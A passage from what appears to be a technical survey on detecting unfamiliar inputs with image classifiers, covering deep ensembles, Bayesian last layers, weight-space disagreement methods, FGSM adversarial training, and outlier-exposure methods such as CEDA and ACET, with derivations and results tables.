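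Averaging the networks' logits instead of their probabilities gives a different result. If three of five networks give class A a probability of 0.99 and the other two give it 0.01, averaging the probabilities gives 0.60 and an entropy of 0.67 nats. The corresponding logit gaps are 4.6 and −4.6, and their average of 0.92 gives class A a probability of 0.71 and an entropy of 0.60 nats. The difference grows with distance from the data. An average of piecewise affine functions is also piecewise affine, so an ensemble that averages logits behaves like one large ReLU network, and its confidence generally tends to 1 far from the data.

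### Where the disagreement comes from

The members of a deep ensemble usually have the same architecture and training data but differ in their random initial weights and in the random order of the training examples. The loss has many minima, so different starting points lead to different networks. Training pushes their outputs to agree on the training examples but not elsewhere. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that these two sources of randomness were enough for good performance in practice.

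Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, measured how much networks trained from different starting points differ. They trained several architectures on CIFAR-10, from a small one with 64% test accuracy to a larger one with 90%. For each pair of networks, they computed the angle between the weight vectors and the share of images that the two networks labeled differently. Snapshots from a single training run were similar on both measures. Networks from different starting points had nearly perpendicular weight vectors and disagreed about many more images.

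Comparing the predictions as well as the weights was important because very different weights can describe the same function. For example, swapping two hidden units along with all their connections changes the weight vector but leaves every output the same.

To save computation, Fort and colleagues also tested ways to get several networks from a single training run. They moved a trained network's weights in random directions, switched off random units (dropout), or drew new weights from a Gaussian distribution fitted to the weights from the last steps of training. The predictions of these variants stayed close to those of the original. Less accurate networks disagree more often because they make more mistakes, so Fort and colleagues divided the disagreement by the error rate. Independently trained networks still combined accuracy and disagreement better than any of the variants, and their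 advantage was larger for harder datasets and more powerful networks.

These comparisons use images like those in the training data. For detection, the networks should agree on familiar inputs and disagree on unfamiliar ones, so disagreement on ordinary test images is only indirect evidence that an ensemble will be a good detector.

Bagging is an older way to make the members of an ensemble differ. Each member trains on its own random sample of the data, drawn with replacement and equal in size to the original dataset of N examples. The chance that a particular example appears at least once in a sample is

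$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{N}\right)^{N} \approx 1 - e^{-1} \approx 0.632$$

With bagging, each network would see only about 31,600 of the 50,000 training images. Deep networks usually do better with more data, so bagging makes each member weaker, and Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that it worsened their results. Bagging can also make the members disagree about familiar inputs, because each is missing a different part of the training set. It is more useful for models whose loss has a single minimum, since different starting points would then lead to the same model.

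### Far from the data, the members vote

The previous section showed that a ReLU network's confidence generally tends to 1 as an input moves away from the data along a straight line. In an ensemble, this happens to every member, but not always in favour of the same class. Call the class that a member ends up favouring its vote, and let nₖ be the number of members that vote for class k. As the members' probabilities approach 0 and 1, the ensemble's probabilities approach the vote shares:

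$$\bar p_k \to \frac{n_k}{M}, \qquad H(\bar p) \to -\sum_{k} \frac{n_k}{M} \ln \frac{n_k}{M} \;\le\; \ln \min(M, K)$$

The bound holds because M members can predict at most M different classes, and there are only K classes. Since each member's own entropy tends to zero, all the remaining entropy is mutual information.

With five members and ten classes, the only possible limits are these:

| Votes | Limiting entropy (nats) |
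|---|---|
| 5 | 0 |
| 4, 1 | 0.50 |
| 3, 2 | 0.67 |
| 3, 1, 1 | 0.95 |
| 2, 2, 1 | 1.05 |
| 2, 1, 1, 1 | 1.33 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.61 |

If five networks each put all their probability on one class, the entropy of their averaged prediction can reach at most ln 5, or 1.61 nats, compared with a maximum of 2.30 for ten classes. This limit rarely matters for detection, because a threshold set on familiar inputs is usually much lower. With a threshold of 0.3 nats, an input is flagged even if only one network picks a different class from the rest. With a threshold of 0.6, it is flagged only if no class gets more than three of the five votes.

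Unanimous votes are a bigger problem because they bring the entropy back to zero. If the five members voted independently and at random, they would all agree on one far-away input in 10,000 with ten classes, but on one in 16 with two classes. Real networks learn from the same data, so they are likely to agree more often. Adding members makes a unanimous vote less likely only if some training runs lead to a different vote. If every network this training can produce favours the same class in some direction, the entropy there will be near zero however many networks the engineer adds.

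Ulmer and Cinà extend their result on a single growing feature to ensembles. If every member's V has no zero entries, then confidence, predictive entropy, mutual information, and the variance of the members' probabilities all approach fixed values as the feature grows. If the relevant columns also have no duplicate entries, each member's probability for one class approaches 1, so the fraction of members predicting each class determines these values.

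Ulmer and Cinà prove that, under certain conditions, an ensemble's scores level off as an input moves further away. The scores could level off at a high value, so the proof doesn't establish their conclusion that ensembles can't reliably detect unfamiliar inputs. For example, if the members' votes split three to two, the entropy stays at 0.67 nats however far the input moves, which is high enough to flag the input as unfamiliar. Ulmer and Cinà suggest that the final level depends on how much the members disagree, but they leave the exact relationship open.

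### Bounding confidence with a random last layer

All five networks in an ensemble can predict the same class, but an average over infinitely many networks can include some that predict each class. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) shows that varying only the last layer is enough. The method keeps the feature extractor fixed, replaces the last layer's weights with a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, and averages the predictions over this distribution.

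Their proof covers two classes, where a single logit, equal to the gap between the two classes, determines the prediction. For features h, this logit has mean μᵀh and variance hᵀΣh. A standard approximation gives the averaged probability as the sigmoid 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) of a softened logit:

$$t = \frac{\mu^\top h}{\sqrt{1 + \frac{\pi}{8}\, h^\top \Sigma h}}$$

Far from the data, the features grow in proportion to the distance. The numerator grows at this rate, but so does the denominator, because the variance grows with the square of the distance. The softened logit therefore approaches a finite limit. The numerator is at most ‖μ‖‖h‖, and the variance is at least λ‖h‖², where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of Σ, so the limit satisfies

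$$|t| \;\le\; \frac{\lVert \mu \rVert}{\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{8}\,\lambda}}$$

The example input in the previous section had a logit gap of 0.5. Suppose this gap also has a standard deviation of 0.5 and, for simplicity, that the gap and its standard deviation grow in exact proportion to the scaling factor.

| Scaling factor | Confidence, one network | Confidence, Gaussian last layer | Entropy, Gaussian last layer (nats) |
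|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| 5 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.51 |
| 10 | 0.993 | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| 20 | 0.99995 | 0.83 | 0.46 |

This limit is closely related to the vote shares. Far from the training data, each last layer drawn from the distribution assigns nearly all its probability to one class, which depends on the sign of its logit. In this example the mean logit is one standard deviation above zero, so 84% of the draws favor the first class. The approximation gives a limit of 83%.

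The Gaussian can come from a Laplace approximation, which is centred on the trained weights and is widest in the directions where the loss around them is flattest. An engineer can apply this to an existing network without retraining it. The softened logit has the same sign as the original, so the predicted class and the accuracy stay the same.

The theorem only puts a ceiling on confidence, and the ceiling may be very close to 1. For example, with ‖μ‖ = 2 and λ = 0.01, the bound on the softened logit is about 32, which allows a confidence indistinguishable from 1. In the table, the confidence still rises with distance, and the entropy falls from 0.67 to 0.46 nats. Kristiadi and colleagues show that a wider prior, meaning a weaker assumption that the weights are small, lowers the confidence far from the training data. But it also lowers the confidence on familiar inputs, so the prior can't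 be too wide. They prove a similar bound for a Gaussian over all the layers, but they test networks with more than two classes only by experiment.

Randomizing the last layer can't undo feature collapse either, because the collapsed inputs look the same to every possible last layer.

### Training networks to differ more

Fort and colleagues found that independently trained networks are more diverse than variants of a single training run. Schweighofer and colleagues compare independently trained networks with all the networks that would fit the training data, and find them too similar to one another. In a toy problem with three classes, every member of their deep ensemble gave little probability to one of the classes at a new point, although other networks that fit the training data well would have predicted that class. They argue that gradient descent first learns to use the input attributes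 most strongly correlated with the label, because these reduce the loss fastest. Networks with different starting weights may therefore rely on the same attributes.

de Mathelin, Deheeger and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Out-of-Distribution Uncertainty Quantification via Weight Entropy Maximization*, give another reason. Weight decay and small initial weights keep all the members among networks with small weights, even though networks with larger weights may fit the data just as well. On the two moons data, their deep ensemble contained only networks that split the plane roughly in half. These networks disagreed between the crescents but agreed in the empty areas behind them.

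Anchored ensembles keep their networks different from one another by changing weight decay to pull each network's weights towards its own random point instead of towards zero. According to *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, this makes the ensemble approximate Bayesian inference, which weights every possible network by its fit to the data and its prior plausibility. In Ulmer and Cinà's plots of the two moons dataset, an anchored ensemble had fewer large areas of constant uncertainty than an ordinary one. But the plots used different scores (mutual information for the anchored ensemble and the variance of the probabilities for the ordinary one), so anchoring may not explain the whole difference.

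Ratzlaff and Li (2019), in *HyperGAN*, train one network to generate the weights of others, so they can produce a hundred classifiers without a hundred training runs. An extra term in the training objective discourages the generator from producing the same classifier every time. On letters from NotMNIST, the networks they generated for MNIST had higher predictive entropy than an ordinary ensemble. Ratzlaff and Li plot these entropies but don't report an AUROC, so it is hard to tell how much better the generated networks separated letters from digits. They measure diversity by how much the sizes of the weight vectors vary. In the first layer, the standard deviation of these sizes was 1.59 for the generated networks and 0.31 for ordinary ones. However, Fort and colleagues show that differences in weights don't guarantee differences in predictions.

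De Mathelin and colleagues' own method, MaxWEnt, learns a distribution over weights that is as wide as the training data allow. It starts from a trained network with weights w̄ and adds random noise to each weight. Training adjusts the scale sₖ of the noise on each weight to minimize

$$\mathbb{E}_{w \sim q}\big[L(w)\big] - \lambda\, H(q)$$

where q is the distribution over weights, L is the training loss, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. H(q) is the entropy of the weights, which is different from predictive entropy. For a linear model with squared error, the best scale has a simple formula:

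$$s_k^2 = \frac{\lambda}{a_k^2}$$

Here aₖ² is the average squared value of feature k in the training data. With λ = 0.01, a feature with a typical size of 1 gets a noise scale of 0.1, and one with a typical size of 0.01 gets a noise scale of 10. On familiar inputs, each feature then adds noise of about 0.1 to the output. If an unfamiliar input has a value of 1 for the second feature, the noise from that feature rises to 10, and the sampled models disagree strongly. De Mathelin and colleagues derive a similar relation for the hidden units of deep networks, so unfamiliar inputs can be detected when they activate units that rarely respond to the training data.

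On the two moons data, MaxWEnt raised entropy in many of the areas where the ordinary ensemble made confident predictions, but entropy remained too low directly behind each crescent. De Mathelin and colleagues attribute this to the sigmoid, which maps different large outputs of the same sign to nearly the same probability. They also report that MaxWEnt ranked in the top three in every configuration of a detection benchmark that included more than thirty other methods.

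The wide distribution of weights can reduce accuracy on familiar data, so De Mathelin and colleagues suggest using the full distribution to detect unfamiliar inputs and a narrower version to classify the rest. They also argue that the usual practice of choosing settings by their loss on held-out familiar data favours narrow distributions. Two methods can have almost the same loss on familiar data even if only one is uncertain on unfamiliar inputs.

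### Searching for a network that disagrees

Schweighofer and colleagues look for disagreement separately for each new input. Their method, QUAM, starts from a trained network and changes its weights so that its prediction for that input moves as far as possible from the original, while the fit to the training data stays almost as good. If w is the original weight vector, δ the change and 𝒟 the training data, the search solves

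$$\max_{\delta}\; D\big(p(y \mid x, w),\, p(y \mid x, w + \delta)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \log p(w \mid \mathcal{D}) - \log p(w + \delta \mid \mathcal{D}) \le \gamma$$

D measures the difference between the two predictions, and γ limits how much less plausible the new weights can be, given the training data. In practice, QUAM normally runs one search per class, pushing the prediction towards that class. If it succeeds for several classes, the training data don't determine the input's label. Schweighofer and colleagues call the networks it finds adversarial models. These are unrelated to adversarial training, which alters the inputs.

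The final score is the average divergence from the original network's prediction to those of the networks found along the way, weighted by how well they fit the data. It therefore measures disagreement with the original network rather than the predictive entropy of an average. The table compares the AUROC of this score, of a deep ensemble scored in the same way, and of the original network's entropy. The network was trained on MNIST for the first four rows and on ImageNet for the last.

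| Unfamiliar data | Entropy of one network | Deep ensemble | QUAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.986 | 0.988 | 0.994 |
| KMNIST (Japanese characters) | 0.966 | 0.990 | 0.994 |
| EMNIST | 0.888 | 0.924 | 0.937 |
| Omniglot (characters from many alphabets) | 0.973 | 0.983 | 0.992 |
| ImageNet-O | 0.626 | 0.709 | 0.753 |

QUAM's advantage over the ensemble is small on the MNIST tasks and larger on ImageNet-O, a set of images chosen because ordinary ImageNet classifiers misclassify them with high confidence. Even there, an AUROC of 0.753 means that about a quarter of the random pairs are in the wrong order.

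For ImageNet, the ensemble in the table consisted of complete networks of different sizes. Schweighofer and colleagues also tried an ensemble that needed less compute because its members shared one feature extractor and only the last layer was retrained. Its AUROC was 0.562, worse than the entropy of a single network. With fixed features, the cross-entropy loss of the last layer is convex, so training from different starting points leads towards much the same solution. This is probably why the members didn't disagree in a useful way. QUAM also changed only the last layer in this experiment, and it had the best result. So there are last layers that fit the data and disagree about the new image, but ordinary training from random starting points doesn't find them.

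QUAM's searches take a lot of computation because it has to repeat them for every new input. Schweighofer and colleagues report that running it on all of ImageNet-O and a second test set still took less computation than training one more member of the ensemble. In a system that runs for years, though, the computation spent on searches keeps adding up, while an ensemble needs training only once and then a single pass through each member per input.

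## What does adversarial training change, and on which inputs must it act?

Adversarial training changes the inputs that each network learns from, whereas ensembles raise entropy by averaging networks that disagree. It usually shifts each training input slightly in the direction that raises the loss, while keeping the original label. This makes the logits change more gradually around the training data and tends to lower confidence, but it doesn't require high entropy on unfamiliar inputs. Other methods add training examples meant to represent unfamiliar inputs and reward uniform predictions on them. These methods work well on inputs that resemble the added examples and much less well on others.

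### The fast gradient sign method

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, on purpose, so that a network misclassifies it. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced a quick way to compute one, the fast gradient sign method. It uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, whose entry gᵢ gives the rate at which the loss rises as feature i increases. A small change η to the input raises the loss by about the sum of all the products ηᵢgᵢ. If no feature may change by more than ε, this sum is largest when every feature moves by the full ε, up where gᵢ is positive and down where it is negative:

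$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x\, \ell(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here θ is the network's weights, y is the label and ℓ is the loss. If the gradient is (0.2, −0.5, 0.01) and ε = 0.1, the method adds 0.1 to the first and third features and subtracts 0.1 from the second, which raises the loss by about 0.1 × (0.2 + 0.5 + 0.01) = 0.071.

When an input has many features, small changes to each can add up. For example, a linear score over the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, with all weights of size 0.5, changes by 0.01 × 784 × 0.5 = 3.92 if every pixel shifts by 0.01 in the worst direction. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel out and typically change the score by only 0.14.

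Predictive entropy is an unreliable way to detect adversarial inputs, because a network can misclassify them with high confidence and therefore low entropy. With a perturbation size of ε = 0.25 on pixels between 0 and 1, Goodfellow and colleagues' network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

### The training loop

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues include adversarial training as an optional step in their recipe for deep ensembles. Each network goes through the same loop:

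1. Draw a batch of training examples and compute the loss and its gradient with respect to every input feature.
2. Shift each feature by 1% of its range in the training data, in the direction given by the sign of the gradient.
3. Compute the loss on the shifted inputs, using the original labels.
4. Add the two losses and update the weights to reduce the sum.

Each network computes the shifts from its own current weights, so the altered inputs differ between networks and change during training. The networks can still train in parallel because none depends on the others.

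Goodfellow and colleagues used one value of ε for all features. That suits images, where every pixel has the same range, but makes little sense for tables, whose columns can have different ranges. Under the 1% rule, a heart rate that varies from 40 to 180 beats per minute moves by 1.4 beats per minute, and a temperature that varies from 34 to 42 °C moves by 0.08 °C. But the rule is sensitive to data errors, since a single mistyped heart rate of 1,400 would increase the shift for every patient to 13.6 beats per minute.

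Lakshminarayanan and colleagues use adversarial training to smooth the network's predictions, by making the correct label more likely throughout a small box around each training example. Ideally, one would train on every corner of the box, but the box around an MNIST image has 2⁷⁸⁴ corners. A random corner may barely change the loss, so they use the one that the gradient points to. Goodfellow and colleagues' results support this choice. Adversarial training cut their network's error on adversarially altered digits from 89.4% to 17.9%, whereas training with random pixel changes of the same size left it at 86.2%. But when the adversarially trained network misclassified an altered digit, its average confidence was still 81.4%.

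### What happens to a linear classifier

The effect on the logits is easiest to derive for a linear classifier with two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. Its logit gap is w · x + b, and the margin is the gap in favour of the correct class:

$$m = y\,(w \cdot x + b)$$

The cross-entropy loss is ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ), which falls as the margin grows. Its gradient with respect to x is a negative multiple of yw, so the fast gradient sign method shifts the input by −εy sign(w). Since y² = 1, the new margin is

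$$m' = m - \epsilon\, y^2\, w \cdot \mathrm{sign}(w) = m - \epsilon \sum_i |w_i| = m - \epsilon \lVert w \rVert_1$$

The L1 norm, ‖w‖₁, is the sum of the absolute weights. No shift within the box can lower the margin further, because feature i contributes at most ε|wᵢ|. The method is therefore exact for a linear classifier, as *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* (2018) also notes. If each feature has its own shift εᵢ, as in the 1% rule, the margin falls by the sum of the products εᵢ|wᵢ|.

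The loss on the altered input is

$$\ln\!\big(1 + e^{-m + \epsilon \lVert w \rVert_1}\big)$$

(The formula in Goodfellow and colleagues' paper has the right sign only for the class labelled +1.) Steep logits now increase the loss. In the example with 784 pixels, a training image with a margin of 5 has a loss of 0.007. The worst shift reduces the margin to 1.08 and raises the loss to 0.29. With weights that give the same original margin but have half the L1 norm, the shifted margin is 3.04 and the loss is 0.05. Training therefore favours weights that separate the classes without responding strongly to small changes in the input.

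This resembles L1 weight decay, which adds a multiple of ‖w‖₁ to the loss. But weight decay applies the same penalty however large the margins are, whereas the adversarial penalty is inside the logarithm and fades once the margins are large. On MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues found that a weight decay coefficient of 0.0025 on the first layer was already too large and kept the training error above 5%, while adversarial training with ε = 0.25 worked well.

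### Entropy near the data and far from it

Whether this penalty limits confidence depends on how close the training examples are to the decision boundary. An example's distance from the boundary, measured by the largest change to any one feature, is m/‖w‖₁. If every example is further away than ε, even the altered inputs fall on the correct side. Larger weights then reduce both losses, so the weights can keep growing, as they can in ordinary training, and the entropy on the training data keeps falling towards zero.

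If some examples are closer to the boundary than ε, their altered copies cross it, and steeper logits increase the loss on those copies. Suppose there is one feature, ε is 0.01, and every training example lies 0.008 from the boundary. The margin is 0.008 times the slope for the original examples and −0.002 times the slope for their altered copies. The sum of the two losses is lowest at a slope of about 215, which gives the training examples a confidence of 0.85 and an entropy of 0.43 nats. Without the altered copies, the loss would keep falling as the slope increased without limit.

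Even after adversarial training, this classifier gives high-confidence predictions away from the boundary. An input 0.05 from the boundary, about six times as far from it as any training example, has a logit gap of 10.8, a confidence of 0.99998 and an entropy of about 0.0002 nats. An entropy threshold set on the training examples would accept it. Adversarial training has made the slope finite, but with any nonzero slope, the logit gap grows without limit as distance from the boundary increases.

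Deep networks are often nearly linear over a small box. The loss on the altered input is then approximately the original loss plus ε times the L1 norm of the loss gradient, so adversarial training reduces the network's sensitivity around each training example. It leaves a ReLU network piecewise affine, however, so Hein and colleagues' theorem about inputs far from the data still applies. As with temperature scaling, logits with smaller slopes only increase the distance at which the network becomes certain.

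Because the altered input keeps its original label, the second loss is lower when the network predicts that label confidently. This trains the network to make low-entropy predictions within the box, which is desirable for a digit with slightly different pixel values. But a letter differs from every training digit by far more than 1% at many pixels, so it lies outside all the boxes, where neither loss directly constrains the prediction.

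### How confident are adversarially trained networks?

*Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues, 2022) compared 71 adversarially trained networks from a public leaderboard with ordinarily trained networks of the same architectures, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The adversarially trained networks were generally less confident, even on unaltered images, and the difference was clearest when their predictions were wrong. This agrees with the derivation, since smaller logit gaps mean higher entropy. However, some of the leaderboard networks had extra training data that their counterparts lacked, so adversarial training may not account for the whole difference.

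The paper's calibration figures are harder to interpret. For unaltered CIFAR-10 images, it reports an average calibration error of 0.67 for ordinary networks and 0.19 for adversarially trained ones. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network is right about 90% of the time, so even if its confidence were always 1, it would exceed its accuracy by only about 0.1. A value of 0.67 looks more like the average confidence on wrong answers, which is how Grabinski and colleagues define overconfidence. They conclude that adversarially trained networks are consistently less overconfident but not better calibrated in general.

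Detection depends more on the order of the scores than on their level. On unaltered CIFAR images, confidence separated right answers from wrong ones about equally well in both groups. On ImageNet, confidence separated them best in the ordinary network. Adversarial training thus lowered confidence without making it a better guide to errors on unaltered images.

Tests on unfamiliar images are even less favourable to adversarial training. *RobustBench* (2020), which describes the leaderboard, tests how well networks trained on CIFAR-10 detect images from CIFAR-100, SVHN and a set of textures as unfamiliar. Networks trained against shifts limited at each pixel, as in the fast gradient sign method, did worse than ordinary networks. Networks trained against shifts limited in total Euclidean length did about as well as ordinary ones. The network that did best was also trained on worst-case unfamiliar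 inputs.

The effect also depends on the size of the shifts used in training. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective* (2022) compares eight ImageNet-scale networks trained with shifts of different Euclidean lengths. Small shifts barely affected detection, but with a length of 1, the confidence score's average detection error over eight test datasets was 15.32% higher than for an ordinary network.

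A likely reason is that strong adversarial training raises entropy on familiar images as well. The threshold must then rise to keep the false-alarm rate at 5%, and more unfamiliar images fall below it. In the example with one feature, the familiar inputs had the higher entropy. The 1% shifts in Lakshminarayanan and colleagues' recipe are fairly weak, so they seem unlikely to do much harm. The next section covers their measured effect within ensembles.

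### Rewarding uniform predictions on unfamiliar inputs

Goodfellow and colleagues also gave an MNIST network 10,000 images of Gaussian noise, which belong to no class. For 98.35% of them, the network assigned more than half of the probability to one digit, with an average confidence of 92.8%. Training another network on such noise reduced this share to zero without harming its accuracy on digits, but slightly altered noise could still fool it.

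Hein and colleagues developed this idea into two training methods. The simpler one, confidence enhancing data augmentation (CEDA), adds a term for inputs z that an engineer draws from some distribution of stand-ins, p_out:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell_{\mathrm{CE}}(x_i, y_i) \;+\; \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p_{\mathrm{out}}}\Big[\max_k \ln p_k(z)\Big]$$

The first term is the usual cross-entropy loss on familiar inputs. The second is the logarithm of the confidence on the stand-ins, and λ sets its weight. Confidence is the largest of K probabilities, so it can't be lower than 1/K. The second term therefore reaches its minimum, −ln K, only when the prediction is uniform, which is also when predictive entropy is highest.

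Outlier exposure, which Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich proposed at about the same time, has a similar structure. Its stand-ins are images from large existing datasets, and in its usual form for classifiers the second term is the cross-entropy between the uniform distribution and the prediction:

$$\lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p_{\mathrm{out}}}\Big[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \ln p_k(z)\Big]$$

This value is also lowest for a uniform prediction. With ten classes, a uniform prediction gives 2.30 before multiplication by λ, while a prediction of 0.91 for one class and 0.01 for each of the others gives 4.15. Neither method requires labels for the stand-ins, because they all have the same target.

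Hein and colleagues preferred noise to real images as a stand-in for unfamiliar inputs because it requires no assumptions about which unfamiliar images will appear later. They made half of the noise images by shuffling the pixels of training images and the other half by drawing every pixel at random. They then blurred these images and stretched the contrast to give them some of the smooth structure of photographs. Half of every training batch was noise.

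Random samples cover only a small part of the space of noise images, so a network can learn to be uncertain on the samples and remain confident right beside them. Hein and colleagues' second method, adversarial confidence enhanced training (ACET), therefore applies the penalty to the most confident input in a box around each stand-in:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell_{\mathrm{CE}}(x_i, y_i) \;+\; \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p_{\mathrm{out}}}\Big[\max_{\lVert u - z \rVert_\infty \le \epsilon}\; \max_k \ln p_k(u)\Big]$$

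The condition under the first maximum means that no pixel of u differs from the same pixel of z by more than ε, which Hein and colleagues set to 0.3. They approximate the maximum with 40 small gradient steps per image. Like ordinary adversarial training, ACET trains the network on the worst case in a box. But its boxes surround noise instead of training examples, and the network learns to give a uniform prediction there instead of the original label.

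### What ACET achieved

The table gives the mean confidence of networks that Hein and colleagues trained in the three ways. With ten classes, the lowest possible confidence is 0.1.

| Trained on | Tested on | Ordinary | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | MNIST | 0.991 | 0.987 | 0.986 |
| MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | 0.654 | 0.373 | 0.239 |
| MNIST | EMNIST letters | 0.821 | 0.787 | 0.752 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 0.949 | 0.946 | 0.948 |
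| CIFAR-10 | Noise | 0.825 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| CIFAR-10 | Worst case near noise | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.112 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.800 | 0.327 | 0.263 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.764 | 0.761 | 0.764 |
| CIFAR-10 | Classrooms | 0.738 | 0.735 | 0.745 |

CEDA and ACET both reached the minimum confidence on noise. On inputs near the noise, CEDA's confidence was almost as high as an ordinary network's, and only ACET's stayed low. Neither method reduced accuracy much. On CIFAR-10, the test error was 8.87% for both ordinary training and CEDA, and 8.44% for ACET. On MNIST, it rose from 0.51% with ordinary training to 0.74% with CEDA and 0.66% with ACET.

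Training on noise also improved detection of some real images. ACET raised the CIFAR-10 network's AUROC against house numbers from 0.850 to 0.981, and raised the AUROC of a network trained on house numbers against CIFAR-10 from 0.938 to 0.973.

ACET helped little on images that resemble the training data. The CIFAR-10 network's AUROC against CIFAR-100 was 0.856 with ordinary training and 0.852 with ACET, and against classrooms it fell from 0.872 to 0.858. For handwritten letters, the MNIST network's FPR95 improved only from 37% to 31%. Blurred noise is evidently similar enough to house numbers for the uncertainty to carry over to them, but not similar enough to photographs of animals and vehicles.

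ACET doesn't prevent high confidence far from the data either. Hein and colleagues repeated their scaling test on noise images. With ACET, the median scaling factor needed for 99.9% confidence rose from 1.5 to 3 × 10¹⁵ for MNIST and from 8.1 to 45.3 for CIFAR-10, but it stayed at 9.9 for CIFAR-100. Every network still reached that confidence at some factor. When they reset out-of-range pixels to the nearest valid value, the SVHN network still had a confidence above 95% on 50.2% of the scaled images, compared with 3.4% for the CIFAR-10 network and none for the other two.

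Outlier exposure uses real images, so its stand-ins can be closer to the unfamiliar inputs that a photo classifier will receive, but its benefit still depends on which images are chosen. In *Ramifications of Approximate Posterior Inference for Bayesian Deep Learning*, Mitros, Pakrashi and Mac Namee (2020) found that detection is harder when familiar and unfamiliar classes overlap even slightly, and they warn that outlier exposure might not help then. If the stand-ins include images of a familiar class, the two terms of the loss push the prediction for that class in opposite directions.

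### Robustness on one kind of input doesn't transfer to the other

*HALO* (2025) compares training on altered familiar inputs with training on altered unfamiliar inputs in a toy problem, where an input is flagged as unfamiliar if the network's confidence is below 0.9. Without alterations, an ordinary network classified every familiar point correctly and detected every unfamiliar one, but small shifts could push points across both the classification and detection boundaries. Training on one kind of altered input made the network robust only to shifts in inputs of that kind. Only the network trained on both kinds classified and detected correctly under every allowed shift.

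This is a constructed example with clearly separated groups of points, so it shows that one kind of robustness can occur without the other, but not how often this happens. The earlier *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks* (2020) reports that detectors built from deep networks are very brittle under small shifts, and proposes robust training that covers both familiar and unfamiliar inputs. The one leaderboard network that combined both goals and beat the others at detection is further evidence for training on both kinds of input.

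### Training an ensemble to disagree just outside the data

All of these methods require stand-ins for unfamiliar inputs. The method in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Epistemic Uncertainty Adversarial Training* (Everett, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) does not. It perturbs familiar inputs, as ordinary adversarial training does, but trains the networks to be uncertain about the perturbed inputs instead of predicting the original label.

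Their ensembles consist of five networks with dropout, which stays active at test time. Ten random dropout masks for each network give 50 predictions per input, and the score is the mutual information between them, U(x), rather than their predictive entropy. During training, the method draws a shift size ε between 0 and 0.02 at random and moves each input by this amount in the direction that lowers the mutual information. The networks then minimize

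$$\ell_{\mathrm{CE}}(x, y) + \beta \left( \frac{U(x') - U(x)}{\ln K} - \frac{\epsilon}{\epsilon_{\max}} \right)^{2}$$

where x′ is the shifted input, ε_max is 0.02 and β is 5. The second term is zero when the mutual information rises in proportion to the size of the shift. For example, with ten classes and a shift of 0.01, the target is a rise of half of ln 10, or 1.15 nats. Ordinary adversarial training would instead reward all five networks for confidently predicting the original label on a shifted input.

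Everett and colleagues measured detection at false-alarm rates below 1%, because users tend to ignore systems that raise false alarms more often. They used the part of the AUROC in this range, rescaled so that guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. The out-of-distribution inputs were images from another dataset or Gaussian noise.

| Trained on | Unfamiliar data | Ordinary training | Adversarial training, labels kept | Uncertainty training |
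|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.92 |
| MNIST | Noise | 0.53 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 0.97 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Noise | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| CIFAR-10 | Noise | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.97 |
| SVHN | Noise | 0.89 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | Adaptiope (product images) | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
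| ImageNet, 200 classes | Noise | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.91 |

Uncertainty training greatly improved detection for the MNIST and SVHN networks. But it did worse than ordinary training on one task, CIFAR-10 against SVHN, and was barely better than guessing on the most realistic one, ImageNet against Adaptiope. The abstract's claim that scores are at least 0.75 therefore doesn't hold for every row. Adversarial training with the original labels changed most scores only slightly, raising some and lowering others.

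The method also reduced accuracy on familiar images by 5% for CIFAR-10 and 7% for ImageNet, though accuracy stayed within 2% of ordinary training on the other datasets. The five networks can't train independently, because the mutual information depends on all of them. On ImageNet, training took 39 GPU-hours instead of 14.

### Certified bounds on confidence

Everett and colleagues also tested mutual information, which is closely related to entropy. Their results indicate that unfamiliar inputs deliberately built to look familiar can defeat uncertainty scores even from adversarially trained ensembles. ACET offers some protection, but the evidence for this comes from searching near outliers for images that make the network confident. A better search might find such an image where this one found none. *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free* (Meinke,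 Bitterwolf and Hein, 2021) shows that attacks adapted to the defence break two published methods.

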